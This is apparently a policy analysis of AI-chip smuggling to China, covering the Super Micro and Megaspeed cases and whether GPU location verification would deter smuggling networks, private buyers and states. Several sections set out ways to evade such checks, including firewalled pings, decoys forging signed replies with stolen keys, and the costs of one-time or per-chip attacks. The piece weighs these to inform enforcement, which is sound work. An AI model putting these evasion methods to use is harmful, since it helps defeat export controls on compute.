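The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang arranged for a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call only Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Epoch AI thinks Company-1 and Megaspeed are different companies.

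Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but it isn't clear how many went to China. Prosecutors say most did, but the only figure they give for shipments to China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI's count of 80,000 chips covers all the purchases, although under its model as few as half could have reached China. An FBI official quoted in the announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", whereas 80,000 chips would fill about 10,000.

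If the $510 million of servers had the same prices and mix of chips as the rest, they held about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. That alone is enough for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations. The network allegedly moved the servers in about three weeks.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed how fast the orders were growing, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the case. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

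Prosecutors say the conspirators also filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers to show auditors, including for an audit in August 2025. That December, before an inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, put them on replicas, and packed the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

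Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Ron Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when the charges were announced. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the three men deceived it. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but no jury has yet weighed the $2.5 billion figure or the case against Liaw.

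### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed on 17 November that it was leading a criminal investigation of the company, but it announced no charges.

Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 chips is the difference between two counts in press reports. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. The rest may have gone to China, or they could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

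Megaspeed's history looks suspicious. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the chronology in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), drawing on *New York Times* reporting. In October 2023, the Commerce Department blocked sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore entity. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it then got a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. In *Covert Compute*, the C4ADS report on smuggling routes, Kondi (2026) traced Megaspeed to a web of owners who may have ties to China.

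The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that she left the company that August. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether Megaspeed's local unit re-exported chips, according to *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (AsiaOne, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory.

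Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), in the first days of December 2026. He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why the sales stopped, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This was a significant change from 2025, when he had said there was no evidence of any diversion, but he was conceding only that smuggling happened, not that Megaspeed was involved.

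Even the date Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed is unclear. Nvidia and the Department of Justice both say June 2025, but Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that he ordered a block in October, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The block would do little if the server makers that sell Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia kept shipping, and Teter said Nvidia may not have told them about it. McGuire says that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June.

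*Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai* (Faisal, 2026) cites a November 2026 Bloomberg report that a system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, traced its serial number to a shipment to Malaysia in late 2025. It has not named the Malaysian customer and says it doesn't know how the system reached Shanghai. If the report is right, the system is physical evidence that someone diverted those 72 chips, but it doesn't explain what happened to the other 50,000.

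Megaspeed may also have broken the rules without moving any chips to China. If it was really a Chinese company with a Singapore address, as McGuire suspects, its suppliers needed licenses for all 136,000 chips. The 86,000 that Nvidia counted would then be forbidden exports that a location check cannot detect. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by complaining about both smuggling and Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia.

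### Could small orders fill a large cluster?

If there were no Company-1, a developer that wanted 50,000 H100s would have to collect them from ordinary vendors. With that many chips, it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months, or one of 5 × 10^26 in just under ten months.

Epoch AI cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors on Chinese marketplaces, and an August 2024 *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 100 stores. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

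Seized and traced shipments are often about that size or smaller. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that there were 30 servers, which would contain about 240 chips if each had eight. Kondi traced 50 much smaller shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, or about five chips per shipment at the same price per chip as the Malaysian servers.

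| Size of each delivery | Chips | Deliveries needed for 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average shipment that Kondi traced | About 5 | About 10,000 |
| The shipment seized in Malaysia | About 240 | About 210 |
| A common order, according to one vendor | 200 to 300 | 170 to 250 |
| The largest order described to the *Times* | 2,000 | 25 |

If 75 vendors each filled one 250-chip order a month for the same developer, they would complete the 200 orders needed to reach 50,000 chips in under three months. But many sellers that the *Journal* found had only dozens of chips, and at 50 a month each, the same 75 vendors would need more than a year. The developer would also be competing with other buyers. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 chips of all kinds into China in 2025. At that rate, a developer that got a tenth of them would need 21 months to reach 50,000, and the largest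 training runs elsewhere would have grown considerably by then.

CNAS found signs of larger stocks in 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers stated quantities, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards averaged about 400. Together, the listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. If these figures were right, one buyer could fill the cluster from about 40 server listings. But CNAS warns that the data is patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may be advertising the same chips, or chips they would only try to get after receiving an order.

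Small shipments do limit how much a smuggler can lose at once. If customs officers catch 1% of shipments, a buyer who needs 210 of them has an 88% chance of losing at least one, but loses only two on average, or about 500 chips. Small orders also attract less attention. Epoch AI cites a broker called William, who arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation in person.

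### What would the buyer still have to do?

The developer would first need an aggregator to buy the chips from dozens of vendors and check that they are genuine. The Singapore case implies a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 per H100, including its share of the server, so 50,000 would cost $1.25 billion. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the total to between $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion. A private buyer with $1 billion could afford 20,000 to 27,000 chips at those prices, but fewer than 10,000 at the prices sellers in China were asking for H200 servers in October 2026.

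The chips also have to match. Vendors sell whatever they have, and an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. Because chips normally share results after every step, a mixed cluster runs at the pace of its slowest chips unless engineers give those chips less work. Separate cards are also less useful than complete servers, which join eight chips with the fast links a large model needs. Someone combining small shipments would have to turn down many offers or resell what didn't fit.

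Networking and housing the chips are more ordinary problems. The developer needs thousands of switches and a lot of optical cable to connect the servers, but Chinese companies make both. With their servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s draw roughly 70 megawatts. A site that size is large but not unusual in China, and the distributed methods described earlier would let the developer use several smaller ones. A company that already runs data centers could do this work, though it would take months and probably hundreds of people.

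Small traders acting alone cannot supply a frontier run. They could matter as suppliers to an aggregator, but most of the evidence suggests that chips move from large schemes down to small sellers. Prosecutors say that Company-1's servers reached Chinese customers through a network of brokers. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of chips into China between April and July 2025, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of them. Super Micro's servers were popular in that market, and its alleged diversions peaked in the same months. Epoch AI says it can't tell how much of the small distributors' stock comes from large operations rather than small-scale smuggling.

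If large schemes supply most of that stock, the small vendors' chips are not a separate source, and breaking up the schemes would leave those vendors with little to sell. If small smugglers supply it, a determined aggregator could still collect tens of thousands of chips over a year or two after every large scheme had collapsed, though it would itself have become an organized network by then.

### Who uses the diverted chips?

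There is little public proof that any leading Chinese developer has trained a model on diverted chips. People name DeepSeek most often. In December 2025 *The Information*, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model, and Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate this. DeepSeek's account of V3 describes only H800s, chips it could once buy legally.

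The indirect evidence that Chinese developers use American chips is stronger than the evidence that they use diverted ones. CNAS examined 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built by 2025 on publicly known hardware, and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips. But the developers of the other twenty could have used chips that were legal when they bought them, or rented ones. Alibaba's commitment to Megaspeed is similarly ambiguous, because a company that rents computers in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them.

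Big Chinese companies seem willing to buy through questionable intermediaries. Teter confirmed to the House committee that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell them H200s through two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, which press reports had described as possible smuggling fronts. Those sales were to be licensed, so they would not have counted as diversion. When the committee asked about the reports, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

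Kondi has the best evidence on particular buyers. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, she found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The sellers were companies without credentials, and the chips were usually a small part of a much larger contract. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, so these buyers are a concern for military research, not frontier training. Kondi counted only chips named in the records, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

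### Does the Chinese government direct any of this?

The Chinese government tolerates the trade. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI points out, and vendors advertise them on public websites. Kondi found the universities' purchases in official records, which suggests the buyers weren't worried about their own authorities.

The most direct claim of state involvement concerns Lui. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said in the announcement of Lui's arrest that he had allegedly sold "the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI technology. If a court confirms this, the state was the customer for roughly 10,000 chips. But the other American officials quoted in the announcement referred only to China or to military adversaries, and even if the government bought the chips, it may not have organized the smuggling.

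American officials also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, according to Gioino. That could mean Megaspeed served the Chinese state from the start, or that an intelligence service took an interest in a businesswoman who had access to Nvidia's chief executive. Singapore's government says its own investigation of her is unrelated to espionage.

Beijing's treatment of legal chips is one reason to doubt that it directs smuggling on a large scale. A government desperate for computing power would not leave some 600,000 licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong. This argument is only suggestive, because Beijing could still want Blackwells for a few favored laboratories while protecting Huawei's market from other foreign chips. Private smugglers have also been supplying chips for profit, and while they succeed the state has little reason to take over. We therefore can't infer much from their record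 about what Beijing would do if a location check stopped them.

The smugglers' simple methods are also weak evidence of what they or their buyers could do to the hardware if necessary, because nobody in these cases faced a check that queried the chip itself. None of the cases above includes an allegation that anyone extracted a key from a chip or altered one to hide its location. CNAS found that smugglers used shell companies overseas and relabeled shipments as tea or toys. The closest anyone in these cases came to attacking a device's identity was using the hair dryer to move a serial number from one box to another, to satisfy an inspector who looked at labels.

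## Would location verification stop organized networks and private buyers?

A ping-based check would probably reveal that a smuggling network had diverted 10,000 chips, because that many registered chips would stop replying at about the same time. It probably wouldn't stop that delivery, since the servers would already be packed for shipping. Whether late detection is good enough depends on how badly the network needs another delivery and how quickly BIS reacts.

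### One shipment, stage by stage

A new shell company in Malaysia could order 1,250 servers, each with eight B200s, for owners who plan to send them all to China. There, the 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 130 days. At about $31,000 per chip, the average price in the Super Micro case, the order would cost around $310 million, although the B200s alone may cost more. An order of this size is realistic. Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that smugglers sometimes move 10,000 chips at once, straight into a waiting data center. The shell companies that relabel and re-export the chips then disappear.

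| Stage | What the check shows | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping to Malaysia | Nothing, because the chips are off | Compare export filings with carriers' records |
| Storage in a warehouse | Nothing | Set a deadline for the first reply |
| Running in Malaysia | Fast, signed replies that rule out China | Approve the company's next order |
| Removal from the racks | 10,000 silent chips within days | Demand an explanation, visit the site, freeze new orders |
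| Shipping to China | Nothing | Ask customs services to look for the servers |
| Running in China | Nothing, or replies too slow to confirm Malaysia | Trace the sellers, blacklist or prosecute them |

The shell could send the servers on from the warehouse without ever installing the chips in Malaysia, and tell BIS that its data center was waiting for a power connection, which is a common problem. The only sign of this would be that the chips never sent their first reply. A 90-day deadline for that reply would give the network that long to move the chips, and prosecutors say the Super Micro network moved $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks.

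American investigators have also secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. But they do this only for selected shipments they are already investigating, so the devices wouldn't help with a shell company nobody suspects yet.

A network that wants to place more orders has a reason to run the chips in Malaysia for a while, because signed replies to location checks would make it look like a good customer. Signed replies are also harder to fake than labels. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed a location check because they didn't work and so couldn't have signed a reply.

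Once the chips have replied, removing them is easy to notice. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, a fleet of 10,000 chips loses about 45 a year to breakdowns. A smuggler who doubled the apparent breakdown rate by reporting removed chips as broken would need more than 200 years to remove the whole fleet.

The company could offer another explanation, such as a fire, a bankruptcy or a move to a different building. BIS could test most of these with little effort by asking the owner to reconnect the chips. It could also ask the owner to hand over a few of them. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would give an owner 24 to 48 hours to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. If the whole fleet is on its way to China, a request for ten chips would be enough to show that something is wrong.

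Location verification would probably never show that the chips were in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that Nvidia's tracking tool relies on a software agent that the customer installs. The new owner can choose not to install it or block its traffic. Investigators would have 10,000 serial numbers, the chips' last confirmed address and the names of the companies that sold the servers.

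### The odds of catching at least one chip

Large shipments seem to give investigators a big statistical advantage. Suppose each diverted chip has a small probability p of giving itself away, for example because a technician connects it to the internet before blocking the tracking software. The chance that one chip stays hidden is 1 − p. If the chips are independent, the chance that all n stay hidden is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is:

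1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of catching each chip | 8 chips | 240 chips | 2,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 91% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 21% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2% | 18% | 63% |

At p = 1%, a trader with one server would usually escape, but a network with 10,000 chips would almost certainly be caught. Even a very poor check would probably catch the network.

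This result depends on independence, which is a bad assumption for chips with the same owner. The same engineers would set up all 1,250 servers with the same firewall rules, so a trick that hides one chip will usually hide the rest. If q is the probability that the network has a trick that hides every chip, the formula becomes:

(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

If q is 90%, the chance of catching the 10,000-chip shipment is at most 10%, however large n is. That is hardly better than the 8% for a single server in the first table.

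Several things could produce a high q. Someone might find a flaw that lets any computer forge replies for every chip of a given model. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a smuggler who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements directly. A corrupt employee could change the approved addresses in the register. Blocking the replies also hides where every chip has gone, but if the chips have replied before, it creates the mass silence described above. To avoid that, the smuggling network has to keep thousands of false replies coming from Malaysia, which is much harder than blocking replies with a firewall rule.

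Random return requests restore some of the independence, because the regulator picks the chips. If the shell has diverted 5% of its fleet and can't substitute other chips, a request for 60 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has diverted half, a request for five has a 97% chance.

### What CSET's study found

The most detailed assessment of these methods is the September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET. They judged each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They covered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory-management tools, and geolocation. The geolocation methods included GPS, pings and topology-based methods. Topology-based methods estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

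Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods were not secure enough, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

Here CSET differs somewhat from Avellar and Grunewald, who rate random return requests, a kind of mail-in inspection, as highly effective. The main weakness of these requests is that an owner could put the missing chip's serial number on a different one. Embassy staff could mostly prevent this by powering up the chip and having it sign a message, so random return requests look more promising than ordinary mail-in checks.

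In the CSET simulations described earlier, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This strongly supports choosing pings over inspections, but it only compares the two methods, and pings could still miss most diverted chips.

Pings are cheaper than inspections mainly because a server costs about the same whether it checks a thousand chips or a million. The earlier estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year assumes 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each, according to Transformer. Even the higher figure is about 4% of the price of the imagined shipment. Inspection costs grow with the number of sites. If a visit costs $10,000, a made-up but modest figure, visiting 1,000 sites four times a year costs $40 million.

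CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds less optimistic than IAPS's 2024 estimate. The IAPS figures cover software and servers but not the staff who would have to investigate thousands of chips that don't respond, and those staff could easily cost more than the servers.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists several limitations of location verification, drawn from press coverage of CSET's work. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers, and they can't show who is using a chip. Well-resourced adversaries could also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

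A 20-mile error hardly matters when chips go from Malaysia to China. It matters more if the shell company sells them to another company nearby, because the chips would keep passing the check while BIS had the wrong owner on file. CSET therefore recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. That could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

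The proposed Chip Security Act would have companies hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund. This would protect customers' privacy, but a company with a financial interest in the next sale would help decide whether it is suspicious that 10,000 chips have stopped reporting their location.

### What do ordinary inspections catch?

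BIS already finds some smuggling without location pings. According to Feldgoise, it draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. These sources have led to indictments, but nobody knows what share of smuggling they reveal.

The two largest cases give mixed evidence about inspections. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites exposed the gap of 50,000 chips, but the Super Micro conspirators allegedly had dummy servers ready for the inspectors. One defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

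Inspectors could do better by checking the identity of everyone who shows them around, examining labels for tampering and making sure that the equipment runs, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend. They also note that even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector can sometimes see that a building can't hold the chips its owner bought. The 10,000 B200s in the example would need well over 10 megawatts, which is difficult to fake in a small warehouse.

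Audits also work better when they are a surprise. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, and smugglers who could predict the dates would have time to prepare. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, is right that the word doesn't require random visits, but it doesn't forbid them either.

Pings and inspections work best together. BIS could use daily pings to identify which of a thousand sites had stopped responding, then send inspectors to those few without warning. Empty racks are much better evidence that chips have been moved than an unanswered ping.

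### Why repeat purchases matter

A fairly simple check might constrain smuggling networks because they are businesses that need to keep buying chips. Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips over two years. If Super Micro had stopped selling to it after the first 10,000 failed to respond to location checks, the network would have lost seven-eighths of its supply.

Suppose each shipment of 10,000 B200s has probability d of exposing the network before it can get another. The network then receives 1/d shipments on average, including the one that exposes it. A 100-day training run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 64,000 B200s, or seven shipments, so the network would have to avoid exposure through the first six.

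| Chance that a shipment exposes the network | Average number of shipments | Chance of completing seven |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 25% | 4 | 18% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |

One network would need 52 such shipments for the largest training run that late-2026 hardware allows. Even if each shipment had only a 10% chance of exposure, the network would have less than a 1% chance of completing them all. This assumes that the risk is independent for each shipment, so a network with a reliable way to avoid exposure would have a much better chance.

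A silent batch can also lead investigators to other batches. They can use the serial numbers to find the reseller, then check whether its other customers' chips are still replying. If 40% of one reseller's chips are silent and only 1% of its competitors' are, investigators would have reason to question that reseller. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership for these chips, which would make such comparisons much easier.

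The alarm could also change the legal position of honest sellers. Under BIS's guidance, an exporter must ask questions about a red flag and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. A server maker that knew a customer's last 10,000 chips had gone missing would struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect the next order.

Nvidia has started to use this kind of leverage. It announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. An American server seller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) that it would gladly adopt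 the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

### New shells and slow investigations

This argument is weaker if the network can replace whatever investigators expose. A shell company is cheap to set up, and its owners may have planned to abandon it anyway. Seven shells that each receive one shipment would supply the same 70,000 chips as one shell that receives seven, even if investigators exposed each shell after its shipment.

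Replacing a supplier is harder, because few companies can deliver 1,250 high-end servers, and each would want to know why another unknown startup needs so many. Since November 2026, a shell company in Malaysia has also needed a BIS license. BIS could approve 1,000 chips at first, and more only after those had replied to location checks for several months. A shell might cooperate for a year and then vanish with all its chips, but they would be a year older, and it would have paid for a working data center in the meantime.

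BIS may not have enough staff to do this well. Avellar and Grunewald say that a small budget and outdated technology already make its checks hard to carry out. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully make up the shortfall.

The Megaspeed case shows how long follow-up can take after an inspection. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its export control list only in November 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화*, a Korean news report. That was 17 months after American officials inspected Megaspeed, enough time for more than 20 shipments at the pace alleged in the Super Micro case. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, which may have reduced the harm.

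False alarms would add to BIS's workload. If the system covered 2,000 sites and 2% of them stopped reporting each month for innocent reasons, BIS would get 40 false alarms a month and perhaps one real one. If it had time to investigate only ten, chosen at random, it would have a 24% chance of investigating the real diversion. Ranking the alarms by the number of missing chips would put a 10,000-chip loss at the top of the list. A network could respond by splitting its order among 40 shell companies with 250 chips each, but it would need 40 sets of licenses, leases and bank accounts.

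Penalties are another weak point. CNAS found that China's long history of smuggling American technology had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. A fine does little to deter a shell company with no assets, so enforcement is probably most useful when it reaches the legitimate companies that the network depends on, such as server makers and banks, which have more to lose.

### Chips that the check doesn't cover

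Many of the chips that smugglers want are outside Nvidia's current system. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the signed replies only on Blackwell and its newer Vera Rubin chips, has given no start date for the requirement, and has not said what happens to an operator that refuses.

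The lack of location verification on older chips is at least partly a choice. The H100 contains an identity key, and engineers have demonstrated ping-based verification on it. Nvidia could extend the feature to H100s with a software update, but owners would have to install it, and anyone who had already diverted chips would not. An H100 buyer could therefore ignore the check for now. This matters most for training runs of around 10^26 operations. The largest runs would take more than a million H100s, so older chips are a poor substitute for newer ones at that scale.

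The requirement also applies only to neoclouds. A shell company that claimed to want the chips for its own drug research, for example, might not have to use the tool. A law could close that gap, but the Chip Security Act may not require pings. Rehman points out that the March 2026 version lets the Commerce Department choose among several security mechanisms, including on-site audits, and gives it up to a year to impose a requirement.

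### A buyer that needs only one delivery

A developer that wants only enough chips for one training run has much less to fear from a location alarm than a smuggling network does. Once the chips are in its data center, the developer can block their replies to location checks and start training. BIS can blacklist the shell company and prosecutors can indict the broker, but neither stops the run. Losing access to future shipments hurts the developer only if it wants more chips.

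A buyer who wants only one delivery may not need hardware specialists, because they can leave the location checks unanswered. Sophisticated attacks are more useful to a buyer who wants further deliveries. That buyer could put a decoy in Malaysia that answers the checks with the real chips' keys, so that BIS sees nothing wrong and approves the next order. Better protection for the keys would therefore do more to stop repeat buyers than one-time buyers.

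A private buyer with $1 billion could probably afford such an attack. An attack's cost depends heavily on whether it must be repeated for each chip. A one-time break uses a flaw that, once found, defeats the check on every chip of the same model at little further cost. A per-chip attack requires new labor and equipment for each chip.

Suppose 50 specialists need two years to find a one-time break, at $500,000 per person per year. That would cost $50 million, or $2,500 per chip for a fleet of 20,000, which is less than a tenth of the price of the chips. If a per-chip attack instead takes a technician one day and costs $3,000 per chip, attacking the same fleet costs $60 million. The total is similar, but 100 technicians would need 200 working days and would probably ruin some of the chips. Real costs could be much higher or lower, since nobody has published a reliable price for either kind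 of attack on current chips.

To make key theft less useful, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics, a "fingerprint", instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. If it works on large fleets, a decoy would need more than a stolen key to impersonate a chip, but a buyer could still let its chips stop responding.

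Money limits private buyers more at the purchasing stage. At $31,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 32,000 chips. Smuggled chips sell for one and a half to two times that price, so the same money buys only 16,000 to 21,500 of them. If they were all B200s, they would need roughly 300 to 400 days for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The buyer would also have nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff. The largest run of late 2026 takes about half a million chips, which would cost around $16 billion before any markup.

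This limit does not apply to the big Chinese technology companies, which have far more than $1 billion. They also have more to lose, including licensed H200s, foreign data centers and customers abroad. The listing of Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore shows what Washington can do to such a company. One of them might still accept the risk for an important enough training run, especially if it could buy through brokers and deny knowing where the chips came from.

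Such a buyer could also use each network only once. Seven networks that each delivered 10,000 B200s could supply a 5 × 10^26 run, even if all of them then had to close. A network with a good supplier would want compensation for closing. If it earns $155 million per shipment, a 50% markup on the imagined order, and expects to make four more shipments, it would lose $620 million by closing. That is more than the $465 million the buyer would otherwise pay for the chips. But a newly formed network has no future sales to protect, so it could offer a lower price.

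## What can a state do that a smuggling network cannot?

A state that has diverted AI chips can let them stop answering location checks and keep using them, because nobody can raid its data centers or arrest its officials. It can also spend years looking for a way to make chips give false answers, which few smuggling networks could fund. Ignoring the checks is easier, and probably enough for a state that only wants to finish a training run. The only remedy is a chip that stops working unless it receives permission to run. A state's laboratories matter most against such chips, because it can't keep using them just by ignoring the checks.

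### What advantages does a state have?

Chip makers need laboratories that can find out why a finished chip has failed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same methods help attackers, and Ansari associates the most specialized of these laboratories with states. A state with its own chip industry, such as China, can also use that industry's chip designers. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds that a state may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

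A state also has time to look for flaws. It can start before it diverts any chips, using a few samples of the same model bought legally or from a trader. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. A state that needed two years to find a flaw could therefore still use it.

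A state also has advantages outside engineering. It decides who may enter its data centers, so it can keep American inspectors out and ignore requests to return particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that arrests abroad depend on extradition. A state can refuse to extradite its own officials or the traders who supplied it.

Private companies on a state's territory share some of its protection. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so a developer in Shanghai has much of the state's immunity even if the government is only tolerating the trade, as the evidence so far suggests. But the developer lacks the state's laboratories, and if it has customers or data centers abroad, it has more to lose from American sanctions than the state does.

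### One flaw or 50,000 separate attacks

Suppose a state wants its diverted chips to keep passing the location check. What this costs depends mainly on whether it needs a one-time break or a per-chip attack:

total cost = F + N × c

F is the fixed cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips, and c is the cost of applying the attack to each chip. A one-time break may have a very high F, but its c is close to zero. In a per-chip attack, c includes labor, equipment use and any chips the attackers ruin.

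For comparison, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). At that price, 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.56 billion. The attack costs in the table are invented because nobody has published real ones.

| Attack | F | c | Total for 50,000 chips | Share of the chips' price | Cost per chip for 500,000 chips |
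|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time break | $50 million | $100 | $55 million | 4% | $200 |
| One-time break, ten times harder to find | $500 million | $100 | $505 million | 32% | $1,100 |
| Per-chip attack | $50 million | $3,000 | $200 million | 13% | $3,100 |
| Per-chip attack, ten times costlier to apply | $50 million | $30,000 | $1.55 billion | 99% | $30,100 |

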